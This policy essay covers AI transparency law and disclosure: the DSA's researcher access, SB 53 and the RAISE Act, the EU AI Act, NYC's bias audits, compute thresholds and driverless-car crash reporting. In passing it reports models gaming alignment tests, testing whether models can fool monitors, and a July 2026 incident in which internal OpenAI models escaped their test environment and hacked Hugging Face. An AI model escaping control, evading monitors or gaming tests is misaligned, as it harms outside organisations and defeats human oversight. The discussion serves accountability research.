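Frontier developers give another reason for secrecy. If one of them publishes how it uses AI to speed up its own research, others may copy its methods, and all of them may reach dangerous capabilities sooner. This could harm the public as well as the company, unlike the loss of an ordinary trade secret.

The argument that publishing a figure would help competitors also suits a company that wants to stay ahead, and outsiders can't easily tell which motive is at work. Anthropic gave this reason for redacting most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Helping competitors can also make everyone safer, as when they copy a better way to monitor models for dangerous behaviour.

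A company could publish the size of its speed-up as a range and release the methods behind it after a fixed delay. A year might be long enough, given how quickly AI companies catch up with one another.

### Telling a real concern from an excuse

Operators have an interest in giving these reasons whether or not they are true. Cofone and Strandburg treat this as a principal-agent problem, which arises when an agent acting on behalf of others can pursue its own interests because they can't see what it does. In their view, companies and agencies that use algorithms to make decisions about people act, to varying degrees, on behalf of the public.

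Their test for secrecy claims starts with a system's error profile: how often it wrongly treats people badly, how often it wrongly treats them well, and how these errors differ between groups. They would make operators disclose this profile for any decision system in which society has a significant interest. The pattern then determines how sceptical a court or regulator should be about keeping the rest secret:

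| Errors | What they suggest | How to treat claims for secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Few of either kind, in every group | The operator has probably invested in quality | Take them seriously |
| Many of both kinds | The operator may be cutting corners | Rarely accept them, and ask why the operator uses the system at all |
| A moderate number, balanced and similar across groups | The operator may be investing too little | Look harder if the people affected have little power |
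| A moderate number, mostly of one kind | The operator may prefer the error that costs it less | Presume that it should disclose more, unless it can justify the imbalance |
| A moderate number, with large differences between groups | The operator may be biased against a group or neglecting it | Presume that it should disclose more, unless it can justify the differences |

A system can be right to make one kind of error more often than another. Cofone and Strandburg think that denying food stamps to a family that needs them is almost certainly worse than giving them to a family that doesn't, so a good system would make more mistakes of the second kind. But an operator may also prefer one kind of error because somebody else suffers from it. Cofone and Strandburg cite PredPol, a crime prediction program whose predictions were false alarms 99.4% to 99.9% of the time, depending on the crime. Police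 departments will complain if the software misses a crime, but the people it wrongly flags have no say.

The result of the test can depend on whether it compares the number of errors or the error rates. The welfare system wrongly flags 3,500 honest claims and misses only 500 fraudulent ones, so by count its mistakes mostly hurt honest people. But those errors amount to 3.6% of honest claims and 25% of fraudulent ones, so by rate they mostly favour fraudsters. A regulator using the test would have to decide which comparison matters.

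The difference between groups is easier to interpret. The agency would have to disclose more or explain why honest claimants in Group B are more likely to be investigated, and it could cite the groups' different base rates. Because of such differences, many imperfect systems will trigger the presumption, including some run in good faith. The test is more useful for deciding who must explain themselves first than for detecting bad motives.

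The test also depends on the operator knowing the system's errors. A regulator would have to require random audits of the claims that the system passed. Otherwise, an operator could avoid the test by never auditing them.

### Publishing the evidence or letting evaluators see it

Error profiles work for decisions that someone can check later. They are much less useful for judging whether advanced AI systems might escape human control, because nobody has the right answers to check a company's assurances against.

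In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra argues that outsiders need to see the evidence about risk themselves, because companies' claims are too imprecise for anyone to verify. She adds that the science is immature. For example, when a model does well on an alignment test, it is hard to tell whether its training simply taught it to game the test. Cotra, who has worked on investigations at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, wants companies and outside investigators to produce far more evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that readers can form their own views.

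Publication could help companies learn from each other. Competitors face legal and social barriers to sharing details privately, so they rely on what others publish, which is rarely detailed enough for them to copy a safety method. Publication would also bring in scientists outside the industry, who would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but have less to gain from moving fast. It would also let readers judge whether an evaluator's investigation was rigorous or too lenient, which they can't tell from a verdict alone.

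Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues for a different arrangement, in which the company gives evaluators deep access to its information and has them share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public. The company says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. With that access, evaluators can follow a question into records that would never appear in a public report.

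According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the METR team works in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment staff. Anthropic can't veto the team's findings, but it can require redactions within predefined categories, and it decides what falls within them. METR may tell readers that Anthropic has redacted something and whether a finding depended on the redacted material.

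Access doesn't guarantee a good evaluation. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, told a conference that evaluators also need the right expertise and consistent methods. She also said that repeating a test may require access to the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

Gyges (2026) goes further in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and argues that it is not. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw if they applied to it. Anthropic has compared the arrangement to bank examiners who work inside the banks they oversee, but examiners have legal authority and a bank can't dismiss them.

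Cotra, like Anthropic, accepts that some redactions are necessary, and notes that a METR investigation left out its prompts and code. The harder question is who decides what to redact. As long as Anthropic interprets the redaction categories, readers have to trust it about the evidence it has most reason to hide. A regulator or an arbitrator could settle disputed redactions, and each redaction could expire on a set date unless the company made a new case for it. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

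### Researcher access under Article 40

The EU already has a system in which a public authority decides who may see a company's data. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) covers platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU, or about 10% of its population. The European Commission added ChatGPT to the list of covered services in August 2026 (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT counts as a search engine because it now includes search functions and the DSA has no category for very large AI services (Bruns 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*).

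Researchers can ask a company directly for data that is publicly accessible, such as public posts. *Researchers' access to data, pursuant to Article 40*, a guide from the Romanian regulator ANCOM, confirms that people at nonprofit organisations can make these requests. The European Commission (2025) requires researchers to be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and keep personal data secure. They may use only the data they need to study systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children.

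For data that isn't public, a researcher needs a regulator's approval. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, from the Irish regulator, tells applicants to check first whether public data would be enough. The procedure then has four steps:

1. The researcher applies through an EU portal, either to the regulator in the country where the company is based, which is often Ireland, or to the regulator at home, which forwards the application.
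2. The application has to show that the researcher belongs to a research organisation and meets the conditions on independence, funding, security and necessity. HAKOM's *Verified Researchers and Data Access*, from the Croatian regulator, adds that researchers must commit to publishing their results.
3. The regulator in the company's country decides, and if it approves the application it requires the company to provide the data.
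4. That regulator can end the access later if the researcher no longer meets the conditions, as Mondaq notes in a guide to the Irish process.

The commitment to publish lets the public benefit from data it never sees. For example, a vetted researcher could ask OpenAI for the records needed to estimate how many Europeans show signs of psychosis or mania in a year.

The conversations themselves would be harder to access. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, points out that neither the DSA nor the Commission's detailed rules define "data", and that companies interpret it narrowly, as predefined sets of aggregated, anonymised numbers. Such numbers might be enough to count people, but someone studying how chatbots reinforce delusions would need to read what the chatbots wrote.

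The procedure began in October 2025. By 20 May 2026, researchers had filed almost 50 requests but none had obtained access, according to *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026). An official told Brandstätter that the process was improving. The day before, the Commission and national regulators had met the companies to help launch the first requests.

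In DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026), a team describes its failed request for TikTok data. The team applied through the Dutch regulator on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, and heard from the Irish regulator on 19 February 2026, around 80 working days later. The application fell short on five of seven conditions, including proof of the team's status, detail about its independence from commercial interests, and evidence that it could keep the data secure. The team may have been suitable but failed to document it. Two of its members had already taken part in a pilot that covered the procedure thoroughly, so newcomers may well find applying at least as hard.

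In the best-known enforcement case, the Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaking the DSA. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) examines what the decision means for researchers. On 16 July 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan for meeting its duties on transparency and researcher access and gave it six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026). X therefore has until mid-January 2027, more than a year after the fine.

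Research delayed this long can come too late for the decision it was meant to inform. Regulators could shorten the delays by requiring companies to prepare the most requested records in advance and keep them in a secure environment. A researcher could then start work soon after approval.

### Dividing up one system's figures

For the welfare fraud system, the agency and its regulator could divide the figures as follows. The regulator can see everything in the table, so the second column lists who else can:

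| Figure | Who else sees it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The four counts of correct and mistaken decisions, for each large group | Everyone | They show who bears the errors and don't help anyone avoid a flag |
| Appeals that people could have made, did make and won | Everyone | Claimants can judge whether an appeal is worthwhile |
| What the software predicts, and from what kinds of data | Everyone | Readers can spot a bad proxy, and rivals learn little |
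| Money recovered, and the cost of the system | Everyone | The money is public, and legislators need to compare the system with the old process |
| Expected errors at several possible cutoffs | Everyone, but without the cutoffs themselves | Legislators have to decide how much hardship to accept in order to prevent fraud |
| The facts behind one person's flag | That claimant | They can correct mistakes, and the facts are private |
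| Exact rules and cutoffs | Evaluators now, and everyone once the agency has replaced them | Fraudsters could use the current ones |
| Counts below ten | Vetted researchers, in a secure room | They could identify people, but may reveal harm to small groups |
| Individual claims, without names | Vetted researchers, in a secure room | Researchers can look for harms that the agency hasn't counted |
| The supplier's code and training procedure | Evaluators, under a duty of confidentiality | They may contain real trade secrets |
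| Ways of evading the system that the agency hasn't fixed | Evaluators now, and everyone after a fix | Publication would help fraudsters |
| Near misses that staff report in confidence | Everyone sees totals only | Staff may report more openly if nobody can identify them |

The agency should publish the table as well, with a date for reviewing each restriction. Claimants and journalists would then know which figures exist and could ask for any that the agency no longer has a good reason to withhold.

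## What the law requires to be reported, and to whom

No law yet requires anything as complete as the welfare agency's table. Most reporting duties for AI cover one industry or one kind of harm, and many let the operator decide what to measure.

Reporting rules vary in whom and what they cover. California's SB 53 has applied to frontier developers since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will apply to them from 1 January 2027. The EU AI Act covers the most capable general-purpose models and "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and deciding who gets welfare benefits. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online services to report on how they moderate content. New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers that screen applicants with software. The US federal government has a voluntary arrangement for testing models before release.

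| Duty | Trigger | Who receives the information, and when | What the public sees | Maximum penalty | Who chooses the metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, transparency report | Release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | Everyone, by the time of release | The report, with redactions | $1 million per violation | The developer |
| SB 53, incident report | A "critical safety incident" | California's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | Yearly totals without company names | $1 million per violation | The law defines the incident |
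| SB 53, internal use | An assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | The same office, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Nothing | $1 million per violation | The developer |
| RAISE Act, incident report | A safety incident | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | The office's annual report | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | The law defines the incident |
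| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A "serious incident" | The national regulator, within 15 days, or sooner for the worst cases | No duty to publish | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | The law defines the incident, and the provider chooses performance metrics |
| EU code of practice, model report | Putting one of the most capable models on the EU market | The EU's AI Office, around the time of launch | A summary, where needed | The same, under the AI Act | The developer |
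| DSA, transparency report | Moderating content | Everyone, yearly, or every six months for the largest services | The report | 6% of worldwide turnover | The law requires an error rate, and the platform calculates it |
| Local Law 144, bias audit | Using software to screen applicants | Everyone, before use and from an audit less than a year old | A summary of the audit | $500, then up to $1,500 for repeat violations | The law |
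| US testing framework | Release of a top model | The federal government, up to 30 days before release | Nothing so far | None | Unknown |

### California and New York

SB 53 applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations). The heaviest duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these companies must publish a safety framework that explains how they define and assess dangerous capabilities. When they release a model, they must summarise their risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators.

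The developer chooses the tests and thresholds, but breaking its own framework is a violation. This is better than a promise nobody can enforce, but it also gives the developer a reason to promise little. A numerical limit, such as the one xAI set for lying, gives the state something definite to enforce, unlike a promise of "appropriate safeguards".

The ban on misleading statements may be more useful against figures that make a model look safer than it is. A frontier developer must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models. If a developer published a model's hacking score from a single attempt, knowing the score was five times as high with several attempts, the state could argue that the omission was misleading. The developer would have a defence if it had acted in good faith and its statement was reasonable under the circumstances.

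The Act covers a narrow set of harms. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack or help with a biological weapon, will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. It would not have required OpenAI to report that GPT-4o flattered its users. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clause covers only large developers.

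Even for those, the maximum penalty of $1 million is small. Anthropic took in about $5 million an hour in the first nine months of 2026, so the penalty equals about 12 minutes of its revenue. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Under the EU AI Act, a company with annual revenue of $40 billion could be fined $1.2 billion.

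New York's law originally differed more from California's. The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 used the cost of computing to decide which developers it covered, but lawmakers had agreed to replace this with the $500 million revenue test, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. It has two tiers of duties, most of which fall on large developers, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

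*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the amendments adopted some of California's key definitions but kept important differences, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident, compared with California's 15 days. The rule-making power of New York's Department of Financial Services may matter more in the long run. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes this power as broad, and the department could use it to standardise what developers report. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no such general power, so the legislature has to make any change to the definitions there.

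### The European rules

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor performance after sale, under a plan that each provider writes. Providers must also state the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. The supplier of the welfare agency's software could meet this requirement by leading with the software's uninformative accuracy of 96%. But providers must also report performance on particular groups where appropriate, which might reveal the gap between Group A and Group B. These duties were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and welfare, but the EU moved to postpone them to December 2027.

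The Act defines serious incidents more broadly than SB 53 does. They include a single death, serious damage to property or the environment, and a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Discrimination by welfare software could therefore be reportable even if nobody is injured. But the provider would first have to conclude that the software had caused such a breach, and a high false positive rate in one group doesn't establish that by itself. The provider must report an incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if someone has died and two days if the incident is widespread or seriously disrupts critical infrastructure.

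Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the Act by following a code of practice. Those that sign it send the AI Office a model report covering the model's risks, tests and safeguards. The developer chooses most of the tests, as in California, but an official reads the full report and can ask questions. The European Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2026.

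The DSA comes closer to specifying a metric, because it requires "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of automated moderation. The largest services have to break these down by language, which could show that software works well in German but badly in Maltese. Since 2025 the reports have also had to follow a common template. But the Act gives no formula for the error rate, and a platform could calculate it in several ways. For example, if its software removes 100,000 posts, users appeal 4,000 of the removals and the platform restores 2,000 posts, the error rate could be 2% of removals or 50% of appeals. If people checked a random sample of the removals and disagreed with one in ten, it would be 10%. The last figure is the best because it doesn't depend on who appeals, but it still leaves out harmful posts that the software missed.

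### A metric fixed by law

New York City's Local Law 144 specifies the formula for the metric it requires. Since July 2023, employers in the city that use software to screen applicants have had to get an independent bias audit, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates. The audit must report an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The impact ratio is the share of a group that the software selects, divided by the share for the group with the highest selection rate.

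| | Applicants | Selected for interview | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 400 | 200 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Women | 300 | 105 | 35% | 35 / 50 = 0.70 |

US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.70 must publish that figure and can then keep using the tool.

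Anyone can understand this metric and compare it across employers, but software can do well on it for the wrong reasons. Software that picked applicants at random would have an impact ratio close to 1, because the formula does not account for whether the people selected can do the job.

Some software scores applicants instead of selecting them. The auditor then compares the share of each group that scores above the median, which may not be the employer's cutoff. If 51% of men and 49% of women score above the median, the employer would publish a ratio of 0.96. But if the employer interviews only the top scorers, and these include 10% of the men and 5% of the women, the ratio of interview rates is 0.5.

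The bigger problem was that few employers published the required documents. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search for these documents from 391 employers, much as a job applicant would. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

Dividing by all 391 employers gives a compliance rate below 5%, but this may be too low because the law may not have applied to all of them. It applies only if the software substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own software does. Some of the 391 may have used no such software, some may have decided that theirs didn't count, and some may have broken the law. Neither the investigators nor an applicant could tell these cases apart.

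In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, an audit of how New York City enforces the law. The city relied mostly on complaints and had received only two in two years, unsurprisingly, since people can't complain about software if nobody tells them it rejected them. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about the law to the city's helpline didn't reach the right department. City officials had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

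A precise formula was therefore of little use without a way to find out which employers had to apply it. The city could require every large employer to file a short statement saying whether it uses screening software and, if it believes the law doesn't cover that software, why not. Officials would then know how many large employers report using such software, and could check a random sample of those that said the law didn't cover theirs.

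### What companies report voluntarily

Between 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on subjects such as outside testing and the security of model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. For the security of model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

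A zero here means the researchers found no public evidence. A company may protect its weights well without describing how, but the public can't tell such a company from one that does nothing. The researchers recommend that companies that make a public commitment also disclose how they are meeting it, in a form others can verify.

These results don't show that voluntary promises work better than laws like New York City's, because the companies that made promises to the White House were few and prominent, and they knew people were watching. A mid-sized employer with an unflattering impact ratio has much less to gain from publishing it.

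The current federal arrangement produces even less public information. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government could test top models before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) casts doubt on whether it is voluntary in practice. Also in June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until July. As of early November, officials would not release details of the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Outsiders therefore don't know what the government measures or what result would lead it to object.

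### Models that nobody has released

In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that none of these incidents triggered a duty under California's SB 53, and the public learned of the hack because OpenAI announced it.

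Explanations for the gap differ. OpenAI wants the law to cover models that are still in training or evaluation, which suggests that the gap exists because the models had not been released. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, blames the law's reliance on the 10^26 trigger. The state said the incident did not meet the threshold for reporting, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

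The Act's wording suggests that the amount of harm was at least a large part of the problem. The definition of a critical safety incident doesn't mention release, and the state's reporting form has to record whether an incident involved internal use. But most of the definition requires actual harm. Loss of control over a model and theft of its weights count only if they cause death or bodily injury, so a foreign government could copy a frontier model and the developer might not have to report it. The one exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

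If this reading is right, lowering the compute trigger or adding unreleased models would not by itself have made the Hugging Face hack reportable. OpenAI's proposal would go further by including conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That is closer to the approach in aviation, where near misses are considered worth reporting because the next one may be worse. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that a lack of safeguards led to the hack (LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026)). The state can evidently sue over an incident that the company never had to report, but only if it learns of the incident some other way.

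SB 53's transparency reports are tied to a model's release. If a company started using a model for its own research in March and released it in September, the public report would be due in September. By then the model could have spent six months writing code for its successor. In the meantime, the Office of Emergency Services would receive summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the public would not, because the Act exempts the summaries from public records requests. According to the California Legislature, an earlier version of the bill would have required these assessments to be made public.

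The EU code asks for a little more on paper. Its model reports must describe how the developer has used the model and expects to use it, including in developing and overseeing other models. But Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, object that neither the code nor SB 53 specifies which facts about internal deployment a company should give. They propose a list:

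| Subject | What the developer would disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How its internal models relate to the public ones; their scores on a few public benchmarks relevant to automating AI research; the share of the company's internal AI use that runs on them, averaged over a month |
| Usage | What tasks the models do; whether they typically run without human steering for minutes, hours or days; the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews |
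| Safety | How the company monitors the models; whether it has tested if they can fool the monitors; their scores on tests for misalignment |
| Governance | Which uses the company forbids; roughly how many employees have access; what it does when a model behaves worryingly |

The list covers any model that does sensitive work inside the company, even if the company also sells it. This is sensible because a model that helps build its successor poses much the same risk whether or not customers can use it. The researchers suggest reporting benchmark scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner.

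They accept that disclosure has risks. News that a company had moved much of its computing power to internal research could push its rivals to do the same, and details of how it monitors its models could help someone evade the monitoring. They propose publishing summaries and giving the details to regulators or evaluators. They also admit that some disclosures may embarrass a company even in summary form.

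The proposal still lets the developer pick the benchmarks it considers relevant, which invites the selective reporting found in model announcements. The share of changes that a human reviews is a better metric because it has a clear numerator and denominator. Developers should report the counts as well, since a company that reviews 95% of changes leaves 50 unreviewed if there are 1,000 in a month and 5,000 if there are 100,000. AI agents may well increase the total. Regulators should also ask what a review consists of, because an expert who approves a change every ten seconds is probably not reading the changes.

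Others want similar duties in federal law or policy. In October 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed making companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

### A trigger that only the operator can check

SB 53's main duties depend on how many operations a developer used to train a model, which only the developer knows. In a statement accompanying Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. In many cases they used "considerably less", as quoted in backslashN's Shortform (2026), which adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later training on reward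 signals.

Anthropic probably remains a frontier developer, because one model above the threshold is enough and "most" does not mean all. But SB 53 requires transparency reports and incident reports only for frontier models, so Anthropic seems to have had no duty under the Act to publish a transparency report or tell the state about a critical incident for most of its 2026 models. It publishes safety documents anyway. The Act encourages developers to report incidents with smaller models but doesn't require it.

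Some people thought the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations was too low. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, April 2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed it by the end of 2028, which could leave regulators with more models than they could examine closely. That may still happen, but better training methods now let a company build a very capable model with less computing power, so a fixed threshold can miss models at the frontier while catching older, weaker ones that needed more.

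The laws also differ in what they count:

| | California | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| What counts | The original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications | All computing that goes into training, including the generation of synthetic training data |
| Models below the threshold | Not covered | The Commission can still designate them if they are capable enough |

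New York also uses 10^26, but the two states differ over synthetic data, which is material that an AI model produces for training. That difference could decide whether a model is covered. A model might need 6 × 10^25 operations for its original training run, 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, and 2 × 10^25 for an older model to write some of its training data. The stages that California lists come to 9 × 10^25, just under the threshold. Including the synthetic data brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26, which is over it. The California text doesn't mention synthetic data, so a developer could argue for the lower total, and nobody outside the company would know that the question had come up.

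Outsiders can't settle such cases by estimating training compute. Ritchie (2026) notes in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that independent estimates can be wrong by a factor of up to 30. If researchers estimated 10^26 for a model, the true figure could be anywhere from about 3 × 10^24, below both thresholds, to 3 × 10^27, far above both. Researchers can't estimate the figure at all for half of the models on the chart Ritchie discusses, including most at the frontier.

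Ritchie and colleagues at the research site Our World in Data want companies to publish the figure for every model, which developers could do immediately because they already know it. The figure would also help people forecast AI progress. If progress comes mainly from more computing power, the time needed to build chip factories and power stations will limit it, but it could go much faster if it comes mainly from better methods. Anthropic's statement gives only an upper limit for most of its models, without saying which ones.

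One reader of Ritchie's article objected that companies count operations in different ways, so their figures would not be comparable. This is a good reason to define the figure in law. California and the EU have each already had to write a definition, and a regulator could require companies to report each stage's total separately, so that readers could add up the stages they thought should count. The argument for secrecy is harder to dismiss, because rivals can learn from a company's training compute how efficient its methods are. McCandlish acknowledges this drawback but argues that the issue has become too important to keep the information secret, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

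Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the trigger for large developers to 10^25. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because it believes its training is more efficient. He also wants rules to consider what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) had advised regulators to update their thresholds and combine them with other metrics.

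Compute has an advantage over capability as a trigger because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. It can't measure capabilities until it has a model to test, and then it has an interest in a low score. The EU's approach seems the better compromise. Most developers can know in advance whether they will meet the compute threshold, and the Commission can add a model that turns out to be more capable than expected for its compute. An even lower threshold would cover more models for a while, but better training methods would gradually make it obsolete too.

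SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to advise the legislature, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, on whether to change the definitions that trigger the law's requirements. The department must consider whether people other than the developer could verify that a model is covered, which they can't do under the current definition.

### How California might revise its law

In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, published *Trust but Verify*, a guide to putting SB 53 into practice. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe the Act's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. The state has to decide which companies the law covers, how detailed their frameworks must be, and how officials should sort urgent incident reports from minor ones, and they stress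 that these early decisions will shape the system for years. They also advise California to build its capacity for evaluation, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research.

The guide's advice on evaluation is probably its most urgent, because SB 53 gives the state plenty of information but few ways to check it. A large developer must describe in its framework how it uses outside evaluators, but the Act doesn't require an independent audit or give officials a right to test a model. The guide discloses that some of the people who worked on it have since joined organisations with a stake in the outcome, including Anthropic, OpenAI and California's Office of Emergency Services.

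State officials reached similar conclusions a week later. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom recommended independent testing at every stage from training to deployment, wider incident reporting, and an emergency power to order dangerous models shut down. Xavier Becerra, who takes over as governor in January, has promised to move quickly on legislation.

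On 7 December, lawmakers introduced AB 1, a bill that would rewrite much of SB 53. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *RTFB* that it would lower the threshold to 10^25 operations, strengthen enforcement and place evaluators inside the companies. Mowshowitz strongly supports the bill but expects lawmakers to fix some technical problems first. If the evaluators could see the training records, the developer would no longer be the only one able to check whether a model exceeds the threshold.

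## A worked case: safety figures for driverless cars

Since 2014, California has required companies that test driverless cars to report crashes, and no other use of AI has a longer record of compulsory public figures. The state began requiring companies that train frontier models to report incidents only in January 2026. It has dropped one well-known metric from the driverless-car figures because regulators learned little about safety from it.

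### Disengagement reports

A disengagement happens when a self-driving system switches off and a person takes over. Under the old California Code of Regulations, a disengagement counted if the technology had failed or if safety required the test driver to take control immediately. Each company had to file a summary every year. Engineers can learn from these events because each may point to a situation the car can't handle. But outsiders also divided the miles driven by the number of disengagements and used the result to rank companies.

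The companies' figures weren't comparable, partly because each company had to judge whether safety had required the driver to act. Suppose a test driver sees a cyclist, isn't sure that the car has noticed, and takes the wheel. One company might report this, while another might replay the scene in a simulator, conclude that the car would have stopped, and leave it out. Even the regulator described the rule more broadly than it was worded. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), which explains the department's new regulations, describes the old duty as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones.

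The metric also penalised caution. A company that told its drivers to take over whenever they felt uneasy would probably run safer tests than one that told them to wait, but it would have a worse figure.

Testing on easy roads improved the figure too. Suppose two companies have identical software, which needs one disengagement per 10,000 miles in the suburbs and one per 1,000 miles downtown:

| | Suburban miles | Downtown miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
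|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 90,000 | 10,000 | 9 + 10 = 19 | 5,263 |
| Company B | 10,000 | 90,000 | 1 + 90 = 91 | 1,099 |

Company A looks almost five times better. Company B could catch up by moving its tests to the suburbs, but its engineers would learn less there.

The California DMV ended disengagement reports in April 2026. According to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the new rules focus on system failures, hard braking and immobilised vehicles, and also require companies to report their mileage. A system failure counts only if a fault stops the system from driving reliably and a person takes over in response, so the figure no longer includes takeovers that happen only because a test driver is nervous.

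The company still has some discretion over what counts as a malfunction. If every sensor works but the software misjudges a cyclist, the company might argue that nothing malfunctioned. Reports of hard braking could reveal some of these cases, because a car's instruments record how hard it braked, whatever the company thinks the cause was.

### What companies must report after a crash

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required crash reports under its Standing General Order since 2021. The order covers both systems that do all the driving and driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while a person supervises. A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, so a company can't avoid reporting a crash by having the software hand back control just before impact.

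NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets these deadlines:

| Result of the crash | System that does all the driving | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Within five days | Within five days |
| A vehicle towed away, but none of the above | Within five days | No report |
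| Damage over $1,000, or less if the car hit something or no other vehicle was involved | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Damage of $1,000 or less because another vehicle hit the car | No report | No report |

The reporting deadline is counted from when the company learns of an alleged crash, even if it hasn't verified the allegation. The maximum penalty is $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

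The current version took effect in June 2025. It ended the one-day deadline for the most serious crashes, introduced the damage threshold, and dropped the required report for months without crashes. Two companies involved with the same car no longer both have to report a crash unless they have different information. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) explains that reports of minor bumps seldom help the agency find defects.

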